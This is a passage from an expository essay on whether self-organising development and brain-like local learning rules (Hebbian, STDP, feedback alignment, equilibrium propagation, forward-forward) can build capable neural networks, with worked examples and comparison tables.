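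*Against cortical reorganisation* describes a follow-up in which researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets recognised lights as visual even when they had to rely mostly on the new pathway, and they lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. This is good evidence that the tissue was making use of its new input. But detecting a light is much simpler than working out the orientation of an edge. The paper therefore interprets the result as a generic computation applied to new signals, rather than as auditory cortex turning into visual cortex.

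Some neurons in the auditory cortex respond to light even in ferrets that haven't been rewired, and *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* maps them. The auditory cortex can also take on another sense without surgery to redirect axons. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 132 neurons in three ferrets that had lost much of their hearing when young. Touch activated 72% of the neurons, compared with 1% in hearing animals. The sample is small, but the difference is very large.

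In all these animals, the new input reached a cortex that already had considerable structure. As *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* explains, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with similar features throughout. Gradients of gene products then establish its regions, and neural activity only partly directs the formation of finer modules within them. A programmer reproducing this process would need to supply the sheet, the gradients, the relays and working eyes as well as the learning rule.

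### Maps that organise themselves

Early computer models showed that some of this structure can form with little instruction. In *Self-organization of orientation sensitive cells in the striate cortex* (1973), Christoph von der Malsburg randomly connected a model retina of 19 cells to a sheet of 338 model neurons. He stimulated the retina with bars of light at nine angles. Synapses strengthened when the cells on both sides were active, and neurons excited their neighbours and inhibited those further away. After 20 rounds, individual neurons responded to a single orientation, and those that responded to similar orientations were clustered together, as they are in a real visual cortex.

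In *From basic network principles to neural architecture* (1986), Ralph Linsker used a Hebbian rule to train a network layer by layer while its input cells fired at random rather than in response to images. Some cells became sensitive to a spot brighter or darker than its surroundings, and in later layers some came to prefer particular orientations. Structure that seems designed for vision can therefore develop before any visual experience. But Linsker chose the layers, the spread of their connections and the constants in the learning rule, and other choices produce different cells.

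Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising map, published in 1982, is simple enough to work through by hand. Each neuron i has a preferred input wᵢ. When an input x arrives, the neuron with the closest preference wins, and every neuron updates its preference by the rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η hᵢ (x − wᵢ)

where η is the learning rate and hᵢ depends on how close neuron i is to the winner in the network. Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, lie in a row and receive signals from a one-dimensional retina, whose positions run from 0 to 1. Let η be 0.5, and let h be 1 for the winner, 0.5 for its immediate neighbours and 0 for anything further away.

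| Neuron | Starting preference | After an input at 0.9 | After an input at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.306 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A wins when the input is 0.9, so its preference moves halfway there, to 0.75. B is next to A, so it moves a quarter of the way, from 0.2 to 0.375. C doesn't move. The preferences, which were out of order, now run from high to low along the row. When the next input arrives at 0.1, C wins and pulls B down slightly, and the three preferences spread over more of the retina. This order comes from the rule that neighbours move together, without anyone assigning positions to the neurons. Most starting values need many more inputs than this to become ordered.

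Kohonen's rule is local except for choosing the winner, which requires comparing all the neurons. A brain could do this through mutual inhibition, but a program usually searches the list of neurons.

The usual version also reduces η and the neighbourhood size towards zero, so learning eventually stops. *Cognitive Modelling Aspects of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2025) points out that maps in the brain continue to change. After researchers removed an animal's finger, the patch of cortex that had responded to it gradually came to respond to the fingers on either side.

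According to *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026), early models of cortical maps depended on hand-crafted features or fixed wiring rules. Newer models learn features from images or video, and an added training term favours similar responses in nearby units on a simulated sheet, so they better model how maps relate to experience. But they are self-organising only in the broad sense, because training minimises an error for the whole network.

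*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) generalises from maps to the whole brain. It proposes that the short algorithm behind the brain's wiring is network self-organisation, which biologists have studied in the connections from the eye. This is possible, but maps are an easy case because they only have to keep neighbours together, and random waves of activity supply enough information for that. Nobody knows of an equally simple criterion for the circuits behind grammar or planning.

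### Growing a whole network

In 1993, Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratories in Japan, set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. His CAM-Brain project used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change state according to the states of their neighbours. Instructions in the grid steered growing axons and dendrites. A genetic algorithm varied the instructions and kept those that grew networks whose output was closest to a target. De Garis planned to run about 64,000 of these networks on a special-purpose computer, with about 75 million neurons in total, and use them to control a robot kitten.

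The artificial brain never worked, partly because Starlab, the Belgian laboratory that de Garis had moved to, went bankrupt in 2001. The plan also had a problem that money alone would not have solved. Evolution could work out the inside of each module, but people still had to specify what each of the tens of thousands of modules should do and decide how to connect them. That meant designing the mind themselves, which is close to the difficulty that Lanier raised.

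Later projects were much smaller. In *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019), Raghavan and Thomson grew a network from a single computational cell and wired it with simulated retinal waves. The waves produced a pooling layer, in which each unit combines signals from neighbouring inputs, as in many image-recognition networks.

Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, developed a more general method. Every neuron in the growing network contains a copy of the same program, which consists of a few small artificial networks. A typical growth cycle has three steps:

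1. Neurons pass information along their connections, and each updates a list of numbers that represents its internal state.
2. The program uses each neuron's state to compute whether that neuron should produce a new one.
3. The program sets the strength of each connection from the states of the two neurons it joins.

Training adjusts the program, not the grown network. Najarro and colleagues used evolution for the first two tasks in this table and backpropagation for the others.

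| Task | Numbers in the program | Grown network | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) | 162 | 10 neurons, 33 connections | 500 | 500 is the maximum |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) | 868 | 16 neurons, 78 connections | 116 | 200 counts as solved |
| Recognising digits in 8 × 8-pixel images | 13,739 | 98 neurons | 93% | 10% by guessing |
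| Making a simulated cheetah run (HalfCheetah) | 11,889 | 56 neurons | 29 | 43.1 for a directly trained network |

The results show that local growth rules can build very small working networks, but not yet that a short program can build a large one. The CartPole program has about five numbers for every connection it produces, and the Lunar Lander program has eleven. Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are often larger than the networks they grow. More growth steps would make the network larger than the program, but extra neurons did not always improve the score. The backpropagation version scored 130 on Lunar Lander with 37 neurons and only 110 with 77.

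A common failure is that all the neurons become alike, so they all grow in the same way. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues, 2024) solved this by giving each starting cell a permanent label that its descendants inherit. The networks, with up to 100 neurons, learned four simulated movement tasks, including walking on four legs. Without the labels, they made no progress on any task. But evolving the weights directly produced fast runners much sooner on the two hardest tasks.

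Unlike these networks, a brain keeps changing after it has grown. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) let networks of 32 or 64 neurons add and remove connections while performing a task. Some networks first received random input, as a substitute for the spontaneous activity of a developing brain. The networks given this input showed some skill at CartPole on their first attempt, as a newborn animal might, while the others usually needed practice. The networks mostly failed to swing a pendulum upright, and Plantec and colleagues say the method does not yet match standard architectures.

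*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that growth rules themselves contribute to a network's competence. Its system, introduced in *MorphoNAS* (2025), uses 54 numbers to control how simulated chemicals spread, when cells divide or become neurons, and where axons grow. Of the networks grown from 50,000 random sets of these numbers, 4.7% were competent at CartPole, compared with 0.56% of randomly connected networks that had the same numbers of neurons and connections as the competent grown ones.

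This eightfold advantage is encouraging, and unlike the earlier programs, this one can be much smaller than the network it grows. Networks evolved for CartPole had a median of 328 connections. However, connections weakened with distance in the grown networks but not in the random ones, so the advantage may not come entirely from which neurons connect. We also can't learn much about brains from CartPole because it is too easy. About 1.5% of the random programs already played it almost perfectly, so a starting population of 50 will more likely than not include one that does. Evolution found perfect networks within two generations.

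Barandiaran and Stovold (2025), in *Growing Reservoirs with Developmental Graph Cellular Automata*, trained a program to grow reservoirs, which are networks whose internal connections stay fixed while a separate output layer learns to use their activity. In *FlowGenesis* (2026), networks changed size while training on images and news articles. Their starting sizes varied eightfold, but for each dataset they ended within a fairly narrow range of sizes and with similar accuracy. On pictures of clothing, networks that started small grew too large and then shrank, similar to how a brain overproduces connections and then prunes them. Training could therefore determine the number of neurons, but a designer would still have to choose the rules for adding and removing them.

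### Is there a short cut to growth?

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that a genome does not contain a readable description of a brain's wiring, even in compressed form. Each stage of growth creates the conditions for the next, so the information about the wiring appears only as the brain grows. He concludes that the only way to find out what a genome will grow into is to let it grow, and that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a comparable history.

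He illustrates this with Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which each cell is either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries specifies the whole rule. Yet Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general formula can answer every question about what it will eventually do, and often the only known way to find out is to run it step by step.

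The example is good evidence that a short program can be unpredictable, but less follows from this than Hiesinger suggests. A network only has to grow once, because anyone can then copy the result, as people already copy the weights of trained networks. Someone emulating a particular person would scan that person's brain instead of growing a network. And someone building a generic brain doesn't need to predict every synapse, since people with differently wired brains can all speak and plan.

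The Rule 110 argument also concerns predicting what one particular program will do, but an engineer can use a different program that produces a suitable network more directly. Nisioti and colleagues compared growth with a program that generated all the weights in a single step, and found no significant difference on any of their four tasks. They expect growth to become useful on more complex problems, but have not shown this. *The Cost of Becoming* (2026) also found no clear benefit from growth in evolved robots. Robots with a developmental stage had a median fitness of 1.475, compared with 1.610 for robots specified directly, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

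In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) evolved a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and the age of a simulated animal, and returns the strength of the connection between those neurons at that age. It can produce an adult's wiring without first producing a juvenile's. Training at only three ages was often enough for the animal to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light at the ages in between. Networks trained at a single age usually failed at others.

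This is a real but limited short cut. Fehrman and colleagues specified by hand when each neuron appeared, where it was and how quickly it responded. They also evolved the generator rather than deriving it from a biological growth rule. The experiment shows that a useful sequence of networks can have a simple description, but it does not show whether the human brain's sequence does.

Hiesinger's argument applies more strongly to searching for the program. If nobody can predict what a change to the rules will do, researchers have to grow each candidate before they can test it. Plantec and colleagues typically ran 10,000 generations of 128 candidates, with three trials each, or 3.84 million trials for a task such as CartPole. A trial of a human developmental program would include a childhood, which would take centuries to simulate at the speed of Fudan University's brain model. Searching for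 such a program by trial and error is hopeless unless researchers can test parts of it separately or take most of the rules from biology.

### Neurons left to organise in a dish

Living neurons offer another way to test self-organisation. Nobody has to write rules for how they grow or change their synapses, because the cells already contain the genome and the chemistry that expresses it. When biologists spread cortical neurons over a dish, the cells grow new connections and begin to fire in bursts across the whole network.

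*Spatiotemporal bursting in simulated cultures of cortical neurons* (2026) reports that simulated cultures produce these bursts under a simple growth rule and over a wide range of settings, as long as activity and connections affect each other. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* notes that organoids, which are clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, can produce electrical activity that resembles an EEG. Neither the bursts nor the EEG-like activity is much evidence of useful computation, because a network can produce complicated rhythms without using them.

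*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), by Brett Kagan's team, describes DishBrain, a system that connects living neurons to the video game Pong. As *Playing Brains* explains, the team placed about a million mouse or human cortical cells on a grid of electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the cells according to the position of the ball, and activity in another region moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pattern of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. The team expected the cells to organise their activity to make their input more predictable. It reported apparent learning within five minutes, which the control conditions did not show.

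The paper's title drew more criticism than its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), a group of neuroscientists objected to calling the cultures intelligent or sentient. Kagan's team had defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Many simple learning programs would arguably meet this definition, so the result does not show whether the cells feel anything. The narrower claim, that feedback changed how the cultures played, is more plausible. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* analysed cultures from both species to check whether the effect depended on one source of cells.

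Even so, the cultures are very limited. A male fly can walk, feed and court, though its mapped nervous system has only about a sixth as many neurons as the cultures have cells. The fly's neurons grow in an embryo, where gradients and guidance molecules put them in the right places. A flat culture has real neurons and plasticity but little of this organisation, so it is good evidence that the right components and a learning rule will not assemble a capable brain by themselves.

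In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (2026), a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz connected mouse organoids, which have more structure than a flat culture, to the pole-balancing game CartPole. When the organoids performed poorly, an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate, based on what had helped before. The organoids balanced the pole better with this stimulation than with random stimulation or none.

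The coaching makes the result harder to interpret because the coaching algorithm was also learning. In the digital sphinx, a trained network made a worm's connectome appear to produce fly-like walking. A good enough coaching algorithm might similarly produce useful behaviour from tissue that had learned very little. Lasting changes in the organoids' synapses, or improvement that continued after the coaching stopped, would be better evidence that the tissue itself had learned.

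## Can brain-like learning rules train a capable network?

Unlike the Santa Cruz organoids, a brain has no outside coach. Each synapse has to change in response to the signals that reach it, and together these changes have to enable a person to read or ride a bicycle.

When a network's output is wrong, a learning rule has to determine which of its many synapses should change and in which direction. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it well enough to train the largest artificial networks, but neurons could not easily do the same calculation. The strict version of the self-organisation reply therefore needs a local rule that works about as well.

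### How backpropagation assigns credit

Two weights in a row are enough to show the problem. Suppose an input of 1 reaches a hidden unit through a weight w₁ of 0.5, and the hidden unit's activity reaches the output through a weight w₂ of 2. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, but it should have been 2. A small increase in w₂ raises the output by half as much, because the hidden unit's activity is 0.5. A small increase in w₁ raises it by twice as much, because w₂ doubles the effect. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to this influence and to the error, which is 1:

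change in w₁ = η × 1 × 2 = 2η
change in w₂ = η × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5η

If the learning rate η is 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises to 1.435.

A larger network repeats the calculation layer by layer, starting from the output:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(aₗ),  ΔWₗ = −η δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ

δₗ lists the error assigned to each unit in layer l. Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the table of weights leading to the next layer, read in reverse. σ′(aₗ) is how strongly each unit responds to a small change in its input. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit, and hₗ₋₁ is the activity arriving from the previous layer.

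Even in the two-weight network, the change to w₁ depends on w₂, which belongs to a different synapse. To send errors back, a brain would need a second set of connections with the same strengths as the first, because axons carry spikes in only one direction. This is the weight transport problem. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, count it among the serious objections to backpropagation in the brain. Another is that backpropagation alternates between two phases and sends errors back without affecting the activity of the units they pass through. Bartunov and colleagues know of no evidence that straightforwardly supports separate phases in the brain, and the brain's known feedback connections do affect activity.

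In a survey of alternatives, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) adds that each unit must store its activity from the forward phase until the error arrives. Spiking neurons have a further difficulty because a spike either happens or doesn't, which leaves no useful slope σ′ to put in the equation.

### What a synapse can learn from local signals

The simplest local rule is Hebb's, a version of which organised Linsker's model of the visual system. If x is the activity of the sending cell and y that of the receiving cell, the synapse between them changes by

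Δw = η x y

Used alone, this rule is unstable, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving cell more active, which strengthens the synapse further. Oja's rule adds a decay term:

Δwᵢ = η y (xᵢ − y wᵢ)

Each synapse still uses only its own input, its own strength and the activity of its own cell.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that average zero, each with a variance of 1 and with a covariance of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the weights start at (0.6, 0.2), the average change is η × (0.40, 0.56), so the weaker weight grows faster. Both weights settle near 0.71, where growth and decay balance. (From other starting points, both can settle near −0.71, which only reverses the sign of the output.) The output is then 0.71 × (x₁ + x₂), with a variance of 1.8, the largest possible for weights of the same overall length.

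Oja's rule has tuned the neuron to the strongest pattern in its input, which may not be the useful one. Suppose the inputs measure the loudness of sounds at the two ears. Their sum indicates how loud a sound is, but the animal needs their difference to locate the sound, and the difference has a variance of only 0.2. To measure the difference, the neuron would need weights of (0.71, −0.71), but Oja's rule moves its weights away from those values. More neurons could extract weaker patterns too, but the rule doesn't identify which patterns help the animal.

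Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, also takes account of the order of spikes. If Δt is the time from the sending cell's spike to the receiving cell's, a common version is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0
Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The constants A set the size of the change, and the constants τ set how fast the effect fades. With A₊ at 0.01 and τ₊ at 20 milliseconds, a synapse strengthens by about 0.006 when its cell fires 10 milliseconds after the input. If the cell fires before the input, the synapse weakens. Experimenters have observed this pattern in living neurons, so STDP has better biological support than most rules in this field. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, a network with 6,400 excitatory neurons used it to reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits. That is respectable, but digits are an easy test. Like Oja's rule, STDP also uses no information about whether an answer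 was right.

Three-factor rules add that information with a reward signal:

Δw = η R e

The eligibility trace e is a fading record of recent joint activity at the synapse, which allows the reward to come a little late. R is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The reinforcement that trained Minnick's simulated fly to avoid an odour is a simple example. A brain could broadcast R with a chemical such as dopamine.

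The weakness is that every synapse receives the same R. After a success, a synapse that had just done harm would strengthen along with one that had helped. Over many trials the helpful one should end up stronger, but the more synapses there are, the harder it is to separate one synapse's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Al Mubasher and Awad therefore list the lack of deep credit assignment as the main drawback of these rules.

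A method called e-prop combines eligibility traces with a separate learning signal for each neuron. It has trained spiking networks to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games. Its results were closer to backpropagation's but still worse. The improvement suggests that neurons need signals tailored to them. If so, a brain would need a way to produce and deliver those signals.

### Sending errors through random connections

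Feedback alignment addresses the weight transport problem by sending the error back through fixed random weights, which are not matched to the forward weights.

In the two-weight example, this means replacing w₂ in the correction to w₁ with a random number, b. If b is 0.5, w₁ still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If b is −0.5, w₁ moves the wrong way, and the output falls from 1 to about −1.3. But w₁ soon becomes negative, which pushes w₂ down until it is negative too. The output then rises to the target of 2, with weights of about −1.83 and −1.09. The forward weight, w₂, now has the same sign as the feedback weight, b, although b was never copied to w₂.

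In a deep network, this agreement is only approximate, and error signals become less accurate as they pass through more layers. Direct feedback alignment instead sends the output error straight to each layer through separate random connections. All the layers can then update at once, but the feedback is cruder.

*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main defect of fixed feedback is that it treats every input alike. In backpropagation, a unit's influence on the output depends on the current activity of the rest of the network. Lin and colleagues gave each layer a small extra network, trained to predict the correct answer from that layer's activity. They used this extra network to estimate how a change in the layer would affect the output, and adjusted the error for each input accordingly.

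### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding does not need a separate stream of error messages that leaves activity unchanged. In the version relevant here, the network compares the activity hₖ of each layer with a prediction fₖ(hₖ₋₁) from the layer before, and adjusts its activity to reduce an energy

E = ½ Σ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

When only the input is fixed, every layer can match its prediction exactly, so the energy is zero. Pulling the output towards the right answer creates a mismatch at the last layer. The layers before it shift their activity to reduce the mismatch, which spreads smaller mismatches back through the network. Each weight then changes in proportion to the mismatch on its receiving side and the activity on its sending side, much as in Hebb's rule.

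Equilibrium propagation is a general way to train networks that settle into a low-energy state. *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) introduced it as a method that uses one circuit and one kind of computation throughout:

1. Fix the input and let the network settle.
2. Nudge the output slightly towards the correct answer and let the network settle again.
3. Compare how the energy depends on each weight in the two states, and change the weight accordingly.

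If the strength of the nudge is β and the cost of a wrong answer is C, the nudged network settles to a low value of F = E + βC. The change to a weight w is then

Δw = −(η/β) × (∂F/∂w when nudged − ∂F/∂w when free)

For the two-weight example, let C be half the squared error and β be 0.01. The nudge raises the hidden unit's activity from 0.5 to 0.519 and the output from 1 to 1.048. The shift in the hidden unit's activity conveys its share of the error. The rule then changes w₁ by 1.90η and w₂ by 0.49η, close to backpropagation's 2η and 0.5η. In the limit as β approaches zero, the two methods give the same changes.

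However, something still has to supply the correct answer, apply the nudge and mark the start of each phase. The network also needs connections that carry influence in both directions with matching strengths. Al Mubasher and Awad classify predictive coding as free from the weight transport problem, but in this version the equation that adjusts a layer's activity uses the derivative of the next layer's prediction, which requires the next layer's weights in reverse.

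### Training each layer separately

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It runs the network forward twice, once on a real example and once on a false one, such as an image paired with the wrong label. Each layer has a "goodness" score G, originally the sum of its squared activities. Training raises G above a threshold θ for real examples and lowers it below θ for false ones by minimising

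−log s(G_real − θ) − log s(θ − G_false)

where s is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. No error passes from one layer to another, so there are no backward weights to match. But a synapse needs to receive its layer's total goodness as well as its own signals, and someone has to make the false examples.

The layers also aren't trained to work together. An early layer might discard a detail that is irrelevant to its own decision but useful to a later layer. Backpropagation prevents this by adjusting every layer to reduce the error in the final output.

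### Results on images

Bartunov and colleagues were the first to test several of these ideas on a hard task, classifying images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. They also avoided the usual convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, because separate neurons would have no way to keep their synapses identical.

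Feedback alignment and target propagation both did badly. Target propagation sends back a target activity for each layer instead of an error. Bartunov and colleagues suggested that the existing rules needed improvement, that the field needed new ones, or that brains also depend on other kinds of adaptation. They noted that better tuning and different architectures might help.

The table compares their results with later ones. Al Mubasher and Awad report the figures for the Kolen–Pollack and product methods.

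| Method | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Same network with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation (2018) | No shared weights | 1.7% at best | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment (2018) | No shared weights | 6.9% | 28.6% |
| Kolen–Pollack learning | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Direct feedback alignment, fixed | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
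| Direct feedback alignment, learned (2026) | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Equilibrium propagation in a predictive coding network (2026) | Ten layers | 66.2% | 67.7% |

Kolen–Pollack learning applies the same changes to each forward weight and its corresponding backward weight and lets both decay, so any initial difference between them fades. Its success suggests that a brain would not need to copy weights from one connection to another. It would still need paired connections and a separate path for errors.

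Learned direct feedback trails backpropagation by a wider margin, even when backpropagation is used for part of the training. Lin and colleagues divided the ImageNet network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each. When they divided a similar network into 16 modules for the easier CIFAR-10 test, its accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation throughout. Learned feedback is still much better than fixed feedback. In a small vision transformer tested on ImageNet, accuracy was less than 1% with fixed feedback, 66.3% with learned feedback and 73.6% with backpropagation.

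The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for a brain-like rule. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) came within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation on full-size images. Earlier work had come close only on easier tests. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P, 2025) reported 93.9% on CIFAR-10, comparable to a backpropagation network of similar depth. A thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), trained networks of more than 100 layers, but on simple tasks.

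The ImageNet result is less brain-like than it may sound. The network was convolutional, so it relied on the shared weights that Bartunov's team had ruled out. Kerjan and colleagues simulated the settling on graphics processors and found that the number of settling steps should match the number of layers. Their best version compared two states, one nudged towards the correct answer and the other away from it. A version with only one nudged state per image is easier to imagine in a brain, and it scored nearly as well, at 65.3%.

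Rules that don't approximate backpropagation have done much worse. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, found that versions of forward-forward that rely on a goodness score reached 31 to 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95 to 96% for backpropagation. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a Hebbian method was competitive on CIFAR-10 but lost a lot of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of small images.

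Wu and colleagues tested whether locality caused the gap with backpropagation by dividing a 12-layer network into blocks, keeping the forward-forward objective and allowing errors to flow only within a block. Accuracy rose with each increase in block size, from 53.0% with every layer separate to 78.7% with all 12 layers in one block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%. Letting all the layers exchange errors therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap, and the rest presumably comes mostly from the goodness objective.

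Wu and colleagues propose two causes. Each layer's input keeps changing while the layer before it learns, and different images produce increasingly similar activity in deeper layers, which makes them harder for later layers to tell apart. The proof of the second effect assumes random, independent weights, so it may not describe trained networks well. But when they altered the training updates to cover more directions, a small forward-forward network improved from 47.4% to 57.7%. This supports part of their explanation, although the same network trained by backpropagation was still 21 points better.

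### Results on language

Language is a fairer test in one respect, because the text itself supplies the next word and nobody has to label the data.

Wu and colleagues trained small transformers on web text using backpropagation, forward-forward and local cross-entropy. In local cross-entropy, each layer has its own output and learns separately to predict the next word. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 28 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely words or parts of words.

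| Parameters | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Local cross-entropy did reasonably well, though the ratio of its perplexity to backpropagation's rose from 1.2 to 1.5 as the models grew. Forward-forward had almost stopped improving. The ratios could level off in larger models, but they showed no sign of it here, and the largest model tested had 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. Local cross-entropy is also not strictly local, because it gives every layer the correct word and computes errors across the several operations inside a layer.

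*Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) tests something closer to learning from a broadcast reward. At each step, the program measures how changing the main part of a language model in random directions would affect the error, and gets one number for each direction. The trained model had a perplexity of 387, compared with 150 for the same model under matched backpropagation and 75.5 when backpropagation was tuned separately. This is one run of one small model, but the difference is large, as would be expected when millions of weights are adjusted using only a few numbers.

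### Are spiking language models an exception?

Some language models use spiking units, and their names and descriptions often refer to the brain. The spikes affect how these models run, but most of the learning still comes from backpropagation, so the models are not evidence that brain-like learning has already scaled up.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to make a spiking transformer. Engineers can train an ordinary network and convert its units into spiking ones, or train the spiking network directly with surrogate gradients. In the second method, the network produces real spikes in the forward pass, but the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass, because a spike has no slope that backpropagation can use.

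SpikeGPT, which the review calls the first fully spiking generative language model, was trained directly and has versions with 46 million and 216 million parameters. The model in *NeuronSpark* (2026) was also trained directly, by sending errors back through a smooth surrogate. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) combines the two approaches by converting a trained transformer and then fine-tuning it with surrogate learning.

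The largest example is SpikingBrain, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) says that its developers used a conversion-based method compatible with existing language models. This suggests that much of SpikingBrain's ability came from models trained by backpropagation, so its size is little evidence that local learning works at that scale.

The contrast is clearer in spiking networks for images. Al Mubasher and Awad report that one trained with surrogate gradients reached 85.7% on ImageNet. The STDP network's 95% was on handwritten digits, a far easier test. The architectures also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but spiking networks can evidently perform well. The field lacks a local rule that can train them to that level.

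### Does cortex carry neuron-specific teaching signals?

Backpropagation gives each unit its own correction, while a broadcast reward is the same for every neuron. If cortex learned only from broadcast signals, backpropagation and its close approximations would be poor models of how it learns. Several theorists have suggested that a pyramidal neuron could receive ordinary input on its lower dendrites and teaching signals on its upper ones, so it could handle both at once instead of in separate phases.

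*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that looked for such signals in mice. The researchers chose two groups of four or five neurons in the same patch of cortex and connected their activity to a device. They decided how each group's activity affected the reward, so they knew which neurons should become more active and which less. In ordinary learning, nobody knows the right correction for a given neuron.

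Francioni and colleagues describe the teaching signals in the dendrites as vectorized, meaning tailored to individual neurons. A uniform broadcast could not easily produce such signals, so they are evidence that the cortex can instruct neurons individually.

The result is weaker evidence for anything like backpropagation. The chosen neurons controlled the device directly, like the output layer of an artificial network, where corrections are easy to work out. The hard part of credit assignment is working out corrections for neurons several steps further back, and an experiment on that would need to follow the signals through a chain of cells. The result also doesn't show how the brain computes the signals.

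Lin and colleagues trained artificial networks on a decision task and compared their activity with recordings from prefrontal cortex during the same task. At high accuracy, the networks trained with their feedback method resembled the recordings more closely than those trained with backpropagation. This evidence is indirect, because different learning rules can lead to similar activity.

### Has the strict version worked at scale?

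No published result has shown that strictly local learning can train a highly capable network. Hebb's rule, Oja's rule and STDP are strictly local, but they have succeeded mainly on small problems or in finding patterns that nobody specified in advance. The methods that come close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet do so by approximating its calculation, using matched weights, coordinated phases or an error computed at the output.

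Kerjan and colleagues' result still weakens the case against the strict version. It shows that each weight can change by nearly local signals with little loss of accuracy, provided the network can settle properly first. Researchers still have to remove the remaining help without losing accuracy, and then do the same for language.

Backpropagation has probably been scaled further than local rules partly because hardware and network designs favour it. Graphics processors are very good at the large, synchronised multiplications it requires and much worse at many small independent updates, as Al Mubasher and Awad point out. Engineers have also spent decades choosing architectures that suit it. These advantages do not explain why local methods usually lose on the same small network, or why the gap in language grew with size in Wu's experiments.

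The brain is the best reason to expect that some brain-like learning rule can train a capable network. But a brain begins with much inborn structure and learns by acting in the world, so its success does not show that any known rule would be enough to train a network that starts from random weights. Even if Bostrom was right that the brain uses very few learning rules, researchers would still have to find them and the starting structure they depend on.

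This is a serious gap for emulating a generic human brain by letting it learn from childhood, because a substitute rule could produce a different kind of mind. A copy of a particular person would also need the right rules to keep learning as that person does.

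## Has machine learning solved the software problem, and are its networks like brains?

Nobody has yet trained a highly capable network with strictly local rules, but Kurzweil's reply to Lanier doesn't depend on them. Engineers have been testing his claim on an enormous scale by building large language models, which are self-organising in the broad sense that includes backpropagation.

### How much of a language model do people write?

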